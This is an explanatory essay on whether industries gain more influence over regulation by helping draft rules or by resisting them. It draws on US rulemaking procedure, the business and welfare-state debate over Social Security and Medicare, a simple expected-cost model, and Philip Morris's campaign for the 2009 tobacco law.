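# Whether industries gain more influence by helping to draft the rules they expect to face

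## How rules are written and changed, and what counts as influence over them

When a company expects a new regulation, does it get a rule closer to the one it wanted by helping officials write it or by trying to stop it? Companies in the same industry often choose differently. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the US Food and Drug Administration, while its main competitors opposed it. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European Union's code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI models, and Meta refused to sign.

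Participation in drafting means supplying text, data or negotiated terms for a rule that will bind the participant, while accepting that some rule will exist. Resistance means trying to stop, delay, repeal or overturn a rule, whether by lobbying, election spending, lawsuits or refusing to sign. Outsiders can usually see which course a company took, at least in public. It is much harder to establish whether the company changed the rule, because many people work on a rule before it binds anyone, and it goes on changing afterwards.

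### Who holds the pen

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. An agency rule, or regulation, is a binding text that a government agency writes under powers that a statute gives it. In the EU, a code of practice is a set of commitments that companies may sign, usually to show how they will meet a duty under EU law.

| Stage | US statute | US agency rule | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
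| Agenda | Party leaders and committee chairs | The agency, the White House, or Congress through an order in a statute | EU lawmakers or the European Commission, the EU's executive |
| First draft | Legislators' staff and Congress's own legal drafters, often working from lobbyists' text | Agency staff | Experts whom the Commission appoints, or the companies themselves |
| Comment | Witnesses at hearings, and lobbyists | Anyone who writes in | Companies, researchers and civil-society groups that take part |
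| Final text | Both chambers and the president | The agency, after White House review | The drafters; the Commission may then judge whether the text is adequate |
| Guidance and enforcement | Agencies, and sometimes state officials or private plaintiffs | The agency | The Commission, which enforces the law behind the code |
| Court review | Judges interpret the statute and can strike it down if it violates the constitution | Judges can void a rule that exceeds the agency's powers or lacks good reasons | EU judges review the Commission's decisions |

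In the United States, agency rules are by far the most numerous of these and have the most elaborate procedure. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee 2019) cites a count of 3,410 new federal regulations in 2015, about 30 for every law Congress passed that year.

An agency rule starts with a decision that a problem warrants a rule. Congress can make that decision by ordering an agency to act, sometimes with a deadline, but more often it only permits the agency to act. In one body of rules that Yackee discusses, statutes specifically required fewer than half, and the others usually began at the request of outside interests such as businesses and trade associations. Because companies often ask for regulation, their involvement at the start of a rule doesn't by itself show that they have stopped opposing regulation.

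Agencies make many of the most important choices about a rule during the pre-proposal stage, the months or years before they publish a draft. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski, who interviewed dozens of agency officials, write in *Democratizing Rule Development* that this is when staff decide which problems to take up, which solutions deserve serious study and how to settle the detailed trade-offs. Many people who deal with agencies believe that officials will not make major changes once the draft is out. This is plausible, because officials have already put a great deal of work into the text. Courts also require a draft to give the public fair notice of what may change, so an agency that strays far from its draft may have to publish a new one and start again. Lobbyists and officials commonly talk off the public record during the pre-proposal stage, and researchers have tried to measure what such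 early contact is worth.

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make rules, then requires the agency to publish its draft and take written comments from anyone. As Yackee puts it, the public has a right to participate but no right to influence. The agency must still deal seriously with the comments when it explains its final rule, or a court may throw the rule out, so lobbying groups often file comments partly to build a record for a later lawsuit. A long, technical comment letter from a company can thus be meant to help the agency or to prepare for a lawsuit, and it may well be meant to do both.

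The White House also reviews significant rules through its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, once before the agency publishes the draft and again before it issues the final version. In data that Yackee reports, the office returned about three-quarters of drafts with suggested changes. Between 2005 and 2011, the content of rules that attracted lobbying at the final review changed by 18% on average during that review. For decades the office did not review rules from independent commissions such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees financial markets, but a 2025 executive order extended the reviews to them.

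A final rule binds the public much as a statute does. Officials also issue guidance documents that explain how they interpret their own rules, generally without going through the comment procedure. At some agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, guidance outweighs formal rules. When Yackee wrote, nobody had a full count of guidance documents.

Opponents can still ask a court to void the rule as arbitrary or as beyond the agency's powers. Judges have generally deferred to agencies on scientific and technical questions. They also used to defer on the meaning of unclear statutes, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, which made lawsuits more promising for firms that resist. Opponents can also ask Congress to cancel a new rule through a fast-track vote under a 1996 law. Congress did this once before 2017 and 16 times in President Trump's first term.

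Legislators have no equivalent of an agency's duty to answer comments. A legislator may copy a lobbyist's paragraph into a bill word for word, or ignore it, without explaining why. A bill's sponsor needs votes, so the most useful thing a company can offer may be not opposing the bill, or the goodwill of the legislators who listen to the company.

An EU code gives companies a different kind of leverage because they can refuse to sign, and a code without large signatories embarrasses its sponsors. A company that refuses must still meet the duty in the law behind the code and show compliance some other way. Codes also differ in who drafts them. Platforms and advertisers wrote the commitments in the EU's 2018 code on disinformation, while the Commission had independent experts draft the code for general-purpose AI.

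### What happens to a rule after adoption

A company that gets a clause into a rule does not necessarily get the effect it wanted. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* describes several ways a rule can change without formal repeal. It focuses mainly on the gap between a rule and its interpretation or enforcement, where most of the less visible conflict takes place.

Conversion means using an existing rule for a new purpose without changing its text. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the example of the Sherman Antitrust Act, which Congress passed in 1890 to break up business trusts and which corporations then persuaded federal courts to apply against labour unions. Drift happens when a rule loses effect because circumstances change and its text does not. The US minimum wage drifts because it is not linked to inflation. It buys less each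 year unless Congress raises it, so those who want it lower need only block the increase. Layering adds new provisions on top of old ones, as when a state adds a voucher scheme to a public school system that it otherwise leaves alone, and pupils and money gradually move out of it.

In Mahoney and Thelen's account, which of these to expect depends on how easily the rule's defenders can block change and how much discretion the rule leaves to the people who apply it. When defenders are strong, tight wording pushes challengers towards layering, while loose wording favours drift. When defenders are weak, challengers can convert a loosely worded rule to their own ends or replace a tightly worded one.

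A company that helps draft a rule may fail to weaken a duty but still obtain a vague term or a threshold in fixed dollars, and the value of either may not show for years. Vague terms do not always work in the industry's favour, however. Mahoney and Thelen recount how Congress in 1964 created an equal-employment commission that was weak more or less by design. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts read the law so broadly that it became one of the strongest affirmative-action regimes in the world.

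### Moving the decision somewhere else

People who expect to lose in one institution can try another. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones made this a central part of their theory of policy change in 1993. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) summarises their use of "venue" as an institution that can make authoritative decisions on an issue, such as a department, a congressional committee or a court. In venue shifting, people move a decision to a venue they expect to be friendlier. *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change* (Pralle, 2003) treats the search for a friendlier venue as a key part of any political strategy.

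Both industries and their critics use the method. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, trace the settlement that cost American tobacco companies hundreds of billions of dollars mostly to new legal theories from Mississippi's attorney general, which others then copied. *Making Friends in Hostile Environments* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006) opens with a complaint from the SEC's chairman, relayed by Senator Tom Daschle, that firms that disliked a proposed SEC rule had not engaged with the agency and were asking Congress to limit its authority.

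Their model suggests why that can be sensible. An agency that fears a hostile legislature cannot give a firm what it asks for, even if its officials sympathise, because the legislature would overturn the decision. Lobbying the agency is then wasted effort, and the firm should lobby the legislature instead. By the same reasoning, helping to draft an agency's rule gains a company little when another body constrains what the agency can do.

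In the close circles of officials and interest groups that Cairney describes, members settle their disagreements among themselves, partly because appealing to outsiders brings in more people and reduces each member's influence. A company that helps to draft a rule and then sues over it may wait longer to be invited to help again.

Preemption, a federal law's override of state laws on the same matter, is a venue shift upward. In 1978, for example, Congress barred states from regulating the fares, routes and services of airlines. A federal law can set a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not, and an industry facing several strict states has good reason to make concessions in exchange for a ceiling. The move upward does not always favour business. *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) argues that American employers lost leverage when social policy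 shifted from the states to Washington in the 1930s.

### Influence as a difference

Influence, in the sense that matters here, is the difference between the rule as it turned out and the rule there would have been without the firm's efforts, in the direction the firm wanted. On a simple scale of strictness, let *x* be the rule the firm would like best, *r₁* the actual rule and *r₀* the rule without the firm's efforts. Then

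influence = |*r₀* − *x*| − |*r₁* − *x*|.

Suppose a firm wants a rule with a strictness of 2. The rule would have come out at 9 without the firm's work, and it comes out at 7 with it. The firm's influence is 9 − 7 = 2, although it dislikes the result. Another firm wants a different rule to come out at 7 and gets 7, but it would have got 7 without doing anything, so its influence is zero.

Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, starts from a similar idea of influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens, and points out that a group on the losing side may still have had influence if it averted something worse. But nobody observes *r₀*. Researchers sometimes consider the reversion point, the policy that stays in force if a proposal fails, and *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) reports that assessments of lobbying success differ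 depending on whether they do. Even the reversion point can mislead when a firm is under serious regulatory threat, meaning that it believes some binding rule is likely whether or not it agrees. If this bill fails, the next one may be harsher, or a court or a state may intervene.

Much research avoids the problem of measuring influence by counting access instead. In *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, Dür and De Bièvre (2008) note that many scholars of European lobbying have studied who gets to see decision-makers rather than who changes their decisions. Meetings and seats on drafting committees are easy to count. But officials invite companies because they want data or help in building a coalition, and they can take both without changing the text.

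Agreement with the outcome is also a poor measure of influence. Hacker and Pierson imagine policy options along a line, with one actor preferring the left end and another the right. If the legislature considers only two options, both near the right end, and picks the one further left, the left-hand actor wins the vote. But that win doesn't show that the left-hand actor is more powerful, because it doesn't explain why only those two options were available. Companies also often come to accept a law they once fought, because repeal looks hopeless or because they have managed to soften how it is applied, so an industry's contentment ten years later is poor evidence of who shaped the law. Comparing the outcome with a company's public demands can instead understate its influence. Dür and De Bièvre observe that bargainers exaggerate what they want, so a wide gap between a company's stated position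 and the final rule may hide a result that suits the company well enough.

Some influence is very hard to detect because lawmakers concede a point before anyone asks for it. Dür gives the example of EU farm policy, where the Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react and scales back its reform proposals beforehand. Researchers who looked only for lobbying after the proposal appeared would find little and might conclude that the farmers were weak. They would be especially likely to underestimate the influence of firms that resist, since officials may soften a draft for fear of a firm known for suing, before anyone files a case.

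No available method solves all of these problems. Researchers can trace a decision step by step, ask participants who was powerful, or compare what groups wanted with what they got, and Dür finds fault with all three. Lobbyists tend to boast of their impact and officials tend to deny it. In EU trade policy, campaign groups say business is in control, while business lobbyists complain about the campaign groups' power. Tracing a decision produces better evidence, but two careful people can still disagree about what it shows. For example, an oil-shipping forum helped to prevent a European compensation fund for oil pollution and to move the decisions to international bodies, as it had wanted. The case study nevertheless judged the forum not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thinks a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential, and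 under the definition above he is right, provided the fund would otherwise have gone ahead. Comparisons across many rules avoid some of these disagreements, but they usually miss the history behind each position, so it makes sense to check case studies and statistics against each other.

An industry that wins a single clause has influenced a rule, but regulatory capture requires regulation to be steadily directed toward the industry's interest and away from the public's. In a study of 36 rules from the US Department of Transportation, Yackee found that businesses took part heavily and appeared to influence some of the rules without dominating them, possibly because state and local officials gave the agency another source of information. Baumgartner and Jones describe a more general check on business influence, drawn from the economic theory of regulation. If a regulator favours business too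 much, consumers have a reason to mobilise behind the regulator's opponents. This check works poorly when the public does not notice, which is fairly common with technical rules.

### Joiners and resisters start from different places

Firms tend to join the drafting of rules when they already expect to lose. Hacker and Pierson warn that an apparent policy preference may be only "reluctant acquiescence" from a weak political position. Firms that expect to win have little reason to bargain, and they will often get no rule at all. Companies that helped to write rules could therefore end up with stricter ones than companies that fought them, even if helping gave them influence. A raw comparison of the two groups would measure the strength of the threat they faced and make participation look less effective than it is.

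Comparing companies within one industry removes part of this problem, since they face the same bill at the same time, but it introduces another bias, which can run in the opposite direction. The company that joins may be the one that could comply most cheaply anyway, or whose smaller competitors the rule would hurt, so it will look like a successful negotiator when it mainly benefited from its position. The two groups also affect each other. Officials may give a cooperative firm better terms because its rivals are threatening to sue, and the rivals benefit from any concession it obtains because they are subject to the same rule. In such a case, neither cooperation nor the threat of a lawsuit would have produced the same result alone.

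A fair comparison therefore needs four facts about each rule, whether it concerns cigarettes, carbon, bank capital or AI. The first is how strong the threat of regulation was, judged by what companies could have known when they chose whether to help or fight. The second is who helped to draft the rule and who fought it, including any trade association that fought on behalf of members who were helping in public. The third is what text each side got into the rule or kept out of it, compared with what was likely without them. The fourth is what survived in application after the guidance and lawsuits, which can take ten years to become clear. No rule on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, is close to that old.

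## Why firms stop opposing a rule and start helping to write it

A company may back a rule because it expects to profit from it, or because it expects something worse otherwise. The two motives look much the same from outside, since in both cases the company's lobbyists suggest wording and stop talking about lawsuits. But a company that profits from a rule will usually defend it when political opinion turns against it, while one that gave in to pressure may oppose the rule again as soon as the pressure lifts. The political scientists Irja Vormedal and Jonas Meckling have a theory of when each kind of support appears, which they tested on American climate policy from the 1990s to 2020.

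### Interests, preferences and positions

The theory distinguishes between a firm's interests, preferences and position, which people conflate in everyday speech. A firm's interests depend mostly on how it makes its profits. Its preferences are its ranking of the available policies by how well each serves those interests. Its position is what it tells officials and the public, which it chooses by considering what legislators, rivals and voters will accept.

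A firm's support for a rule is strategic when the firm would rather have no rule but expects something worse if it doesn't back this one. For example, a chemical company that would prefer no rule might support a loose national standard to avoid a strict one. Support is sincere when the firm backs a rule because the rule serves its own economic interest, so a firm that backs a safety rule to ruin a competitor is sincere in this sense, even though it isn't acting out of public spirit.

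Two facts then predict a firm's position: whether the rule would help or hurt it, and whether the political climate favours the rule.

| | Climate against the rule | Climate in favour of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule would hurt the firm | Opposition | Strategic support |
| Rule would help the firm | Silence | Sincere support |

Some firms that would gain from a rule are easy to overlook because they stay silent. They have little reason to support the rule publicly when it has no chance of being adopted and speaking up would make enemies.

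*Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (Meckling, 2015) had already proposed nearly the same grid to explain how companies behaved while the EU was creating its market in carbon permits. It classified firms' strategies by the rule's effect on the firm and by how much regulatory pressure the firm perceived. The four resulting strategies were opposition, hedging, support and non-participation, and hedging is what the later theory calls strategic support. The older term is still useful for a narrower kind of behaviour, in which a firm publicly supports a mild rule while keeping ways to weaken or block it. In 2009, for example, the American health insurers' trade association pledged support for President Obama's health reform. According to *Beyond Obamacare*, an article in the left-wing magazine New Politics, it also quietly sent the US Chamber of Commerce $86.2 million that year to lobby against the bill.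 The article credits this strategy with making the final law friendlier to insurers. That is plausible, but others in Washington also disliked the idea of a competing public insurance plan.

The grid predicts less than it seems to. In almost every industry, some firms go on fighting a rule that would hurt them even when the political climate favours it, which the grid does not predict. One can always reply that these firms perceived less pressure than their rivals did. That may be right, but supporting it takes independent evidence of what managers believed. Vormedal and Meckling accept that they cannot say at what point a firm will switch. They expect it to depend on the firm's size, ownership, leadership and culture, and on how far ahead its investors look. Meckling likewise presented the earlier version of the grid as a statement of probabilities.

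### What moves a firm from one position to another

A firm moves across the grid when politics changes, and down it when its own interests change. The theory names three drivers.

| Driver | How it works on the firm | Support it tends to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Political change | Officials threaten regulation, activists campaign against the firm, or its peers switch first | Strategic |
| Policy change | An earlier rule alters the firm's costs, teaches it something, or binds it and not its foreign rivals | Sincere |
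| Market change | New technology alters what the firm owns and sells | Sincere |

Political change makes opposition more expensive and less likely to work, even though the firm's interests stay the same. In the 1990s the European Commission and Parliament wanted drastic cuts in the heavy metals used to make PVC plastic, and the industry responded by lobbying for self-regulation. Around the same time, European food retailers began to support restrictions on imports of genetically modified food because activists had turned their customers against it. Firms also copy one another. Once a coalition of supporters looks like the group officials will listen to, staying out becomes risky.

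Policy change works more slowly, through rules that firms already live under. Amendments to the US Clean Air Act in 1977 and 1990 set far looser sulphur limits for existing power plants than for new ones, and owners of old coal plants came to value a law that put newcomers at a disadvantage. Airlines opposed the liberalisation of international routes until they learned from experience that it increased demand. When Germany began to require catalytic converters in the 1980s, German carmakers lobbied for the same requirement across Europe so that their competitors would have to pay for converters too.

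The classic case of market change is the English Factory Act of 1833, which banned some child labour and limited working hours. Large urban textile makers supported it as they moved from water to steam power. Their smaller competitors still used water power and depended much more on child labour.

A firm that starts by hedging can come to support a rule sincerely once the rule changes its interests. By the time opponents of Obama's health reform took it to the Supreme Court, insurers, hospitals and employers had spent heavily on complying with it, and they sincerely supported it. If the $86.2 million went where the magazine says it did, insurers had paid people to try to stop the law, which then changed their interests and moved them from hedging to sincere support in about three years.

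### The dispute over business and the welfare state

The distinction between strategic and sincere support comes from a long debate about American social programmes. Business groups have often endorsed a new programme shortly before Congress passed it. Some scholars conclude that employers wanted these programmes and that their support made the programmes possible. Others think employers endorsed them because they expected to lose.

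Hacker and Pierson take the second view of the Social Security Act of 1935, which created federal old-age insurance and led the states to adopt unemployment insurance. They call the employers' behaviour strategic accommodation. Marion Folsom, an Eastman Kodak executive who advised the government on the bill, estimated that only about 5% of employers favoured any such legislation. Robert Lund, the chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers, wanted to keep opposing unemployment insurance. In October 1934 he told a private gathering of employers that the members of a business advisory council almost unanimously thought they ought to oppose it too, but were inclined to "support something which they themselves don't believe in".

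Those who cooperated got very little. Employers made three visible attempts to change the bill, asking for a different way of funding unemployment insurance, worker contributions to it, and an exemption for firms that already had pension plans. All three failed, although the Senate adopted the exemption before giving way to President Roosevelt and the House. Five executives had seats on an official advisory council, but the administration set it up in November 1934, when most of the drafting was over. Southern employers did much better without such seats. Southern Democrats, who held powerful positions in Congress, helped to remove farm and domestic workers from the insurance programmes and to strip out national standards for aid to the elderly poor. In this case, allies in Congress gave employers more influence than seats on an advisory council set up so late.

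Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, makes a similar argument about Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65 that Congress created in 1965. The manufacturers' association and the US Chamber of Commerce opposed the programme in any form until November 1964, when President Johnson won the election in a landslide that brought dozens of new Democrats into the House. The House Ways and Means Committee controlled the bill, and later that month the association told a meeting of large companies that it could count on only two of the committee's members to oppose Medicare. It urged its own members to back a voluntary insurance plan from John Byrnes, the committee's senior Republican, so that they could at least argue for separate financing if Medicare was inevitable. It was also hedging, because it kept asking them to write to Congress against Medicare.

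In February 1965 a member of the association's staff wrote to Byrnes that industry could strongly support five features of his plan. The political scientist Peter Swenson cited this letter as evidence that business interests had shifted. Broockman points out that, on all five features, the staff member was comparing the Byrnes plan with the administration's bill rather than with having no programme. He likens the letter to a patient's request for a less painful root canal, which does not imply that the patient expects to enjoy the operation.

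Swenson (2018), in *Misrepresented Interests*, replied that business support for Medicare was genuine, that business was deeply divided, and that the national associations were poor guides to what companies thought. Swenson calls the manufacturers' association small, unrepresentative and ultraconservative. Large corporations had more to gain from Medicare than its leaders did, and Swenson's evidence includes a 1964 union memo on how much the three big carmakers could save. Swenson also objects that Broockman cannot explain the change in position by fear of a worse alternative, because no such alternative was under consideration. This objection is weak because the administration's bill was already under consideration and nearly everyone in Washington expected it to pass.

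Swenson raises a better objection in *Health Care Business and Historiographical Exchange* (2019). The Byrnes plan covered drugs, outpatient treatment and nursing care, while the administration's bill covered only hospital insurance. An employer who wanted the smallest possible programme would hardly have chosen the Byrnes plan. Perhaps employers cared more about the payroll tax in the administration's bill than about the size of the programme. That would fit the manufacturers' interest in separate financing and would make their support for Byrnes strategic after all.

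Broockman (2019), in *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences*, responds to some of the evidence about large companies. Byrnes recalled General Motors thinking it might come out better in the long run. Broockman suspects that the company may have played down its objections so that Byrnes would focus on bills it feared more, such as a change in labour law. Broockman and Swenson also disagree about what a January 1965 poll of manufacturers showed. They differ partly because Broockman's best evidence concerns associations and Swenson's concerns individual companies. An association can back down under pressure while a few of its largest members privately look forward to the savings.

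In *Bringing Power Back In*, Paster (2015) reviewed this literature across several countries and mostly favoured accommodation as the explanation. Strategic motives explain a large share of the cases in which business accepted new social programmes, while genuine support was rarer and usually arose in exceptional circumstances. Paster also thinks that business groups facing a reform with solid parliamentary support may have more success changing its details than stopping it. Sincere support is probably more common for rules that cover a single industry, because they often hurt some firms much more than others, whereas social programmes put costs on most employers at once.

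### Telling strategic from sincere support

Researchers use two main tests, which work best together. One is to deduce a firm's interests from its assets. A power company that burns mostly coal will lose from a carbon price, and one that runs mostly nuclear plants will gain, whatever their executives say. If a firm backs a rule that its assets suggest would cost it money, its support is probably strategic. Swenson calls facts about economic interests an "indispensable complement" to what firms say. This test can mislead because managers act on what they expect to earn, and two firms with similar assets may have very different expectations. A researcher who already knows which side a firm took may also be tempted to find an interest that fits.

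The other test, which Broockman favours, compares what the same people said at different times and to different audiences. In January 1964 Karl Schlotterbeck of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress that "we do not need social security medicine". In May 1965 he told Congress that some retired people did have a problem paying for hospital care and that larger cash benefits would be the best answer. The membership of Congress had changed in those 16 months, with little change in the economics of health insurance. The Illinois Manufacturers' Association called Medicare "socialistic legislation" in 1964 and a year later signed a joint statement that asked for changes to the bill without objecting to the programme.

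This test works only if the political climate changes during the period studied. A firm that has faced the same threat for ten years may keep stating the same position, and its support will look sincere. Private documents help, but even a private letter like the one to Byrnes can leave out context, because people seldom explain to an ally what both already know.

Bargainers tend to exaggerate their demands, which adds to the difficulty because some firms that appear to resist a rule are only bargaining over it. Broockman notes that others back a bill only to join the negotiations.

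### What firms offer and what they ask for

Officials want an industry's data on what a rule would cost and whether anyone can comply with it. They also need draft text, and a legislator's small staff may cover dozens of subjects, so a lobbyist who brings a workable draft saves them weeks. In 2006 the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff called this kind of help a "legislative subsidy". In their theory, lobbyists mostly give information and labour to legislators who already agree with them, rather than changing minds or buying votes. The help lets those legislators do more for the shared cause.

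When a firm has just stopped opposing a rule, its draft is therefore useful only to a legislator who already wants something close to the milder version. The manufacturers had such an ally in Byrnes, but a firm without one has to rely on the third thing it can offer, a promise not to fight, which also matters to officials who dislike the firm. In 2009 and 2010 many drug companies supported Obama's health reform in exchange for concessions, although Broockman judges that many of them would have preferred no reform. One of the industry's main aims was to keep a clause in a 2003 law that barred Medicare from bargaining over drug prices. The clause survived until 2022, when Congress allowed bargaining over some drugs.

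The more trouble firms could cause by fighting a rule, the more its supporters gain from a promise not to fight. Firms therefore have the most bargaining power when they face a serious threat but could still delay or defeat the rule, and they have none once they are sure to lose. By 1965, a fight over Medicare would have caused President Johnson very little trouble. When the bill was about to leave committee, he told the chairman, Wilbur Mills, to bring it to a vote before the opponents could "get their letters written". Mills, who was usually a friend of business, told Johnson not to worry about the insurance companies because they would have opposed anything.

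In return, firms usually want a milder rule. In 1960 doctors and businesses backed a small programme of medical aid for the elderly poor, hoping it would head off demand for Medicare. Congress passed it, but demand kept growing. Firms may also want a single national rule, especially if they would otherwise have to design several versions of a product.

Protection from lawsuits can be worth even more to firms. In 1910 the National Association of Manufacturers, which later fought Social Security and Medicare, sent questionnaires to 25,000 employers, and 95% favoured automatic compensation for workers injured on the job. Injury lawsuits were expensive and unpredictable, and the compensation laws generally gave workers a fixed payment in place of the right to sue. Hacker and Pierson treat the employers' support as real, and states adopted such laws quickly once business wanted them.

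Finally, a firm may want a rule that costs its rivals more than itself. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a rule adds $2 to a large firm's cost per unit and $5 to that of its small competitors. If the small firms have to raise their prices by $5 to stay in business, the large firm can do the same and earn an extra $3 on every unit. It should therefore want the rule even if nobody is threatening to impose one. Fixed costs have a similar effect. A $10 million testing requirement is 1% of sales for a company that sells $1 billion a year and 20% for one that sells $50 million. Critics suspected Philip Morris of this motive when it supported the tobacco law of 2009. Almost any rule a large firm supports can raise this suspicion, which is hard to settle because large firms can usually comply more cheaply than small ones, even with rules they don't want.

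### When joining pays: an illustration

Suppose a strict rule would cost a firm 100 and passes with probability *p* if the firm resists. If the firm helps to draft a milder bill instead, the rule would cost it 40 and, with its support, passes with probability 0.6. If the milder bill fails, there is no rule. The expected cost is 100*p* for resisting and 0.6 × 40 = 24 for helping, so helping costs the firm less only if *p* exceeds 0.24.

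At *p* = 0.3 the firm should join, because joining lowers its expected cost from 30 to 24 even though it doubles the chance of a rule. At *p* = 0.2 it should fight, because its expected cost is 20 if it fights and 24 if it joins. A firm that joined anyway would be worse off, even though the text it helped write was 60% cheaper than the strict one. People who want regulation face a similar choice, which at *p* = 0.3 is between a 60% chance of a weak rule and a 30% chance of a strong one.

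The threshold moves a good deal as the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Expected cost of joining | Joining pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Milder rule costs 40 and passes with probability 0.6 | 24 | 0.24 |
| The firm's support makes the milder rule almost certain (0.9) | 36 | 0.36 |
| Officials concede little, and the milder rule costs 80 | 48 | 0.48 |
| If the milder bill fails, the strict one returns with probability *p* | 24 + 40*p* | 0.40 |

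The last row is probably the most realistic, because a failed bill seldom ends the matter. In that row, the firm is comparing a certain cost of 40 with the risk of a cost of 100, and it needs to be fairly pessimistic before it helps with the drafting.

Now suppose the firm has rivals, and that a rule drafted with firms' help costs each firm that helped 40 and each of the others 50. This rule passes with probability 0.6 if all the firms help and 0.4 if some help while others resist. If they all resist, the strict rule passes with probability 0.3. The firm's expected costs are as follows.

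| | Rivals help to draft | Rivals resist |
|---|---|---|
| Firm helps to draft | 0.6 × 40 = 24 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| Firm resists | 0.4 × 50 = 20 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |

The firm does best when it helps draft the rule and its rivals fight it, because the firm gets a softer text and the rivals make even that text less likely to become law. If the rivals are already drafting, the firm should fight, since 20 is less than 24. Firms with identical interests can therefore end up on opposite sides, so a split in an industry doesn't prove that its members have different interests.

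A firm without such rivals can fund the opposition itself, as the health insurers reportedly did through the Chamber of Commerce. Its expected cost falls from 24 to 16 as long as officials don't find out. Suppose that if they find out, they restore the strict text and pass it with probability 0.6, which raises the expected cost to 60. Secretly funding the opposition then lowers the firm's expected cost only if the chance of discovery is below about 18%. A firm that expects to deal with the same officials for years should probably want that chance to be even lower.

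Officials can adopt both the strict text and the mild one, a possibility that all of these sums leave out. Wilbur Mills did this in March 1965. Opponents of Medicare had produced two alternatives to the administration's hospital insurance. One was Byrnes's voluntary plan, which also covered doctors' bills, and the other was a programme for the poor drafted by the American Medical Association, which had spent more than $900,000 on advertisements about how little the administration's bill would cover. Mills proposed to combine all three in a single bill, and they became Medicare's Part A, its Part B and Medicaid. One person in the room remembered that Byrnes "just sat there with his mouth open". In the terms of the illustration, the opponents offered a rule that cost 40 to avoid one that cost 100, and they got both, at a total cost of 140.

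## Cigarette makers and the US tobacco law of 2009

In August 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. On that basis it claimed authority over tobacco for the first time and issued a rule against selling and advertising cigarettes to children. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers fought the claim in court. A trial judge largely upheld the agency, an appeals court reversed the decision, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never meant the FDA to regulate tobacco.

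The industry's troubles continued after the ruling. State governments had sued the companies over the cost of treating sick smokers. In 1997 the companies offered to accept limited FDA authority as part of a national settlement, but Congress did not approve the deal. A stricter bill failed in the Senate the next year. The companies then settled with 46 states for $206 billion over 25 years. In 1999 the Justice Department sued them under an anti-racketeering law.

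Philip Morris changed course before the Supreme Court ruled. According to SourceWatch's *Regulatory Strategy Project*, a wiki page on the company's campaign, a draft bill for FDA regulation from the company's law firm is dated January 31, 2000. Philip Morris had won in the appeals court and had a good chance of winning again, but it thought regulation would come by another route even if it won.

Philip Morris's main competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, faced the same lawsuits and also said they favoured regulation in principle, but they opposed the bill that Philip Morris came to support. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) suggests that they were worried about market share. Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes, and the other two together sold about 38%. If a law restricted advertising, smokers might stick to the brands they knew,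 and Philip Morris's Marlboro would keep its lead. In *Thank You for Regulating*, Barker (2009) quotes a veteran lobbyist for a competitor who found Philip Morris's positions "to be nuts."

### What Philip Morris's papers show

The settlement with the states forced the companies to publish their internal papers. McDaniel and Malone (2005) used about 3,000 of them, mostly from 2000 and 2001, in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*. They trace the company's shift to seeking regulation mainly to its bad reputation, which was hurting its share price and political influence. In March 2001 Steve Parrish, the head of corporate affairs, told the board that regulation was part of a plan to have Philip Morris accepted as a normal, legitimate company.

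Philip Morris gave the public a different explanation. It had hired researchers to run 12 focus groups on why a tobacco company might support regulation, and participants found business reasons more believable than moral ones, so the company talked about stability and predictability. In its own poll, telling people that it supported FDA regulation cut the share with an unfavourable view of the company from 50% to 35%.

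Executives also feared stricter regulation. According to a 1995 company paper quoted in PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA Regulation*, an article on an advocacy site, some restriction was inevitable and it was "better to shape the agenda than to stand pat and fight". In a 1998 paper that Landman summarises, the company lawyer Mark Berlind warned that existing law required the FDA to ban any drug or device it could not find safe, so FDA control could lead to "a new Prohibition". He recommended asking for a new system that left adults free to take the risks of smoking. By 2001 the company also expected a Republican Congress to pass a milder law than any later Democratic Congress would. Its support was therefore largely strategic, though a market leader could also hope to profit from limits on advertising.

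Lobbyists gave members of Congress draft wording and objected to what they disliked. When Senator Bill Frist's staff planned to repeal a clause in a 1965 law that protects cigarette makers from some state lawsuits, Philip Morris's chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, told them the company would do everything in its power to kill the bill. The company also showed Republicans polls suggesting that suburban swing voters cared about FDA regulation. Some of these polls steered people towards the company's position. Pollsters first made voters choose between no further regulation, which 53% preferred, and regulating the industry nearly out of existence, which 41% preferred. They then offered a compromise close to what Philip Morris wanted, and 70% accepted it.

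The company tried to hide how closely it was involved. In June 2001 Parrish told the Washington Post that Philip Morris did not back a House bill by Tom Davis, but its public relations firm appears to have written Davis's talking points and a letter asking colleagues to co-sponsor the bill. A Philip Morris lawyer told a member of Congress that opposition from Reynolds and Lorillard was "actually a good thing", because the bill would then not look like a favour to the industry.

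The plan to divide the health groups went back to Project Sunrise, which Philip Morris began in 1995 and meant to run until 2006. The project was meant to keep smoking socially acceptable, and one part of it, called Fair Play, aimed to weaken the anti-smoking movement. In 1996 Joshua Slavitt, a policy director, proposed working with "moderate" groups so that the others would look like prohibitionists. He thought that if a group accepted an offer to work together on youth smoking, the company could advertise the cooperation, and if the group refused, the company could question its motives.

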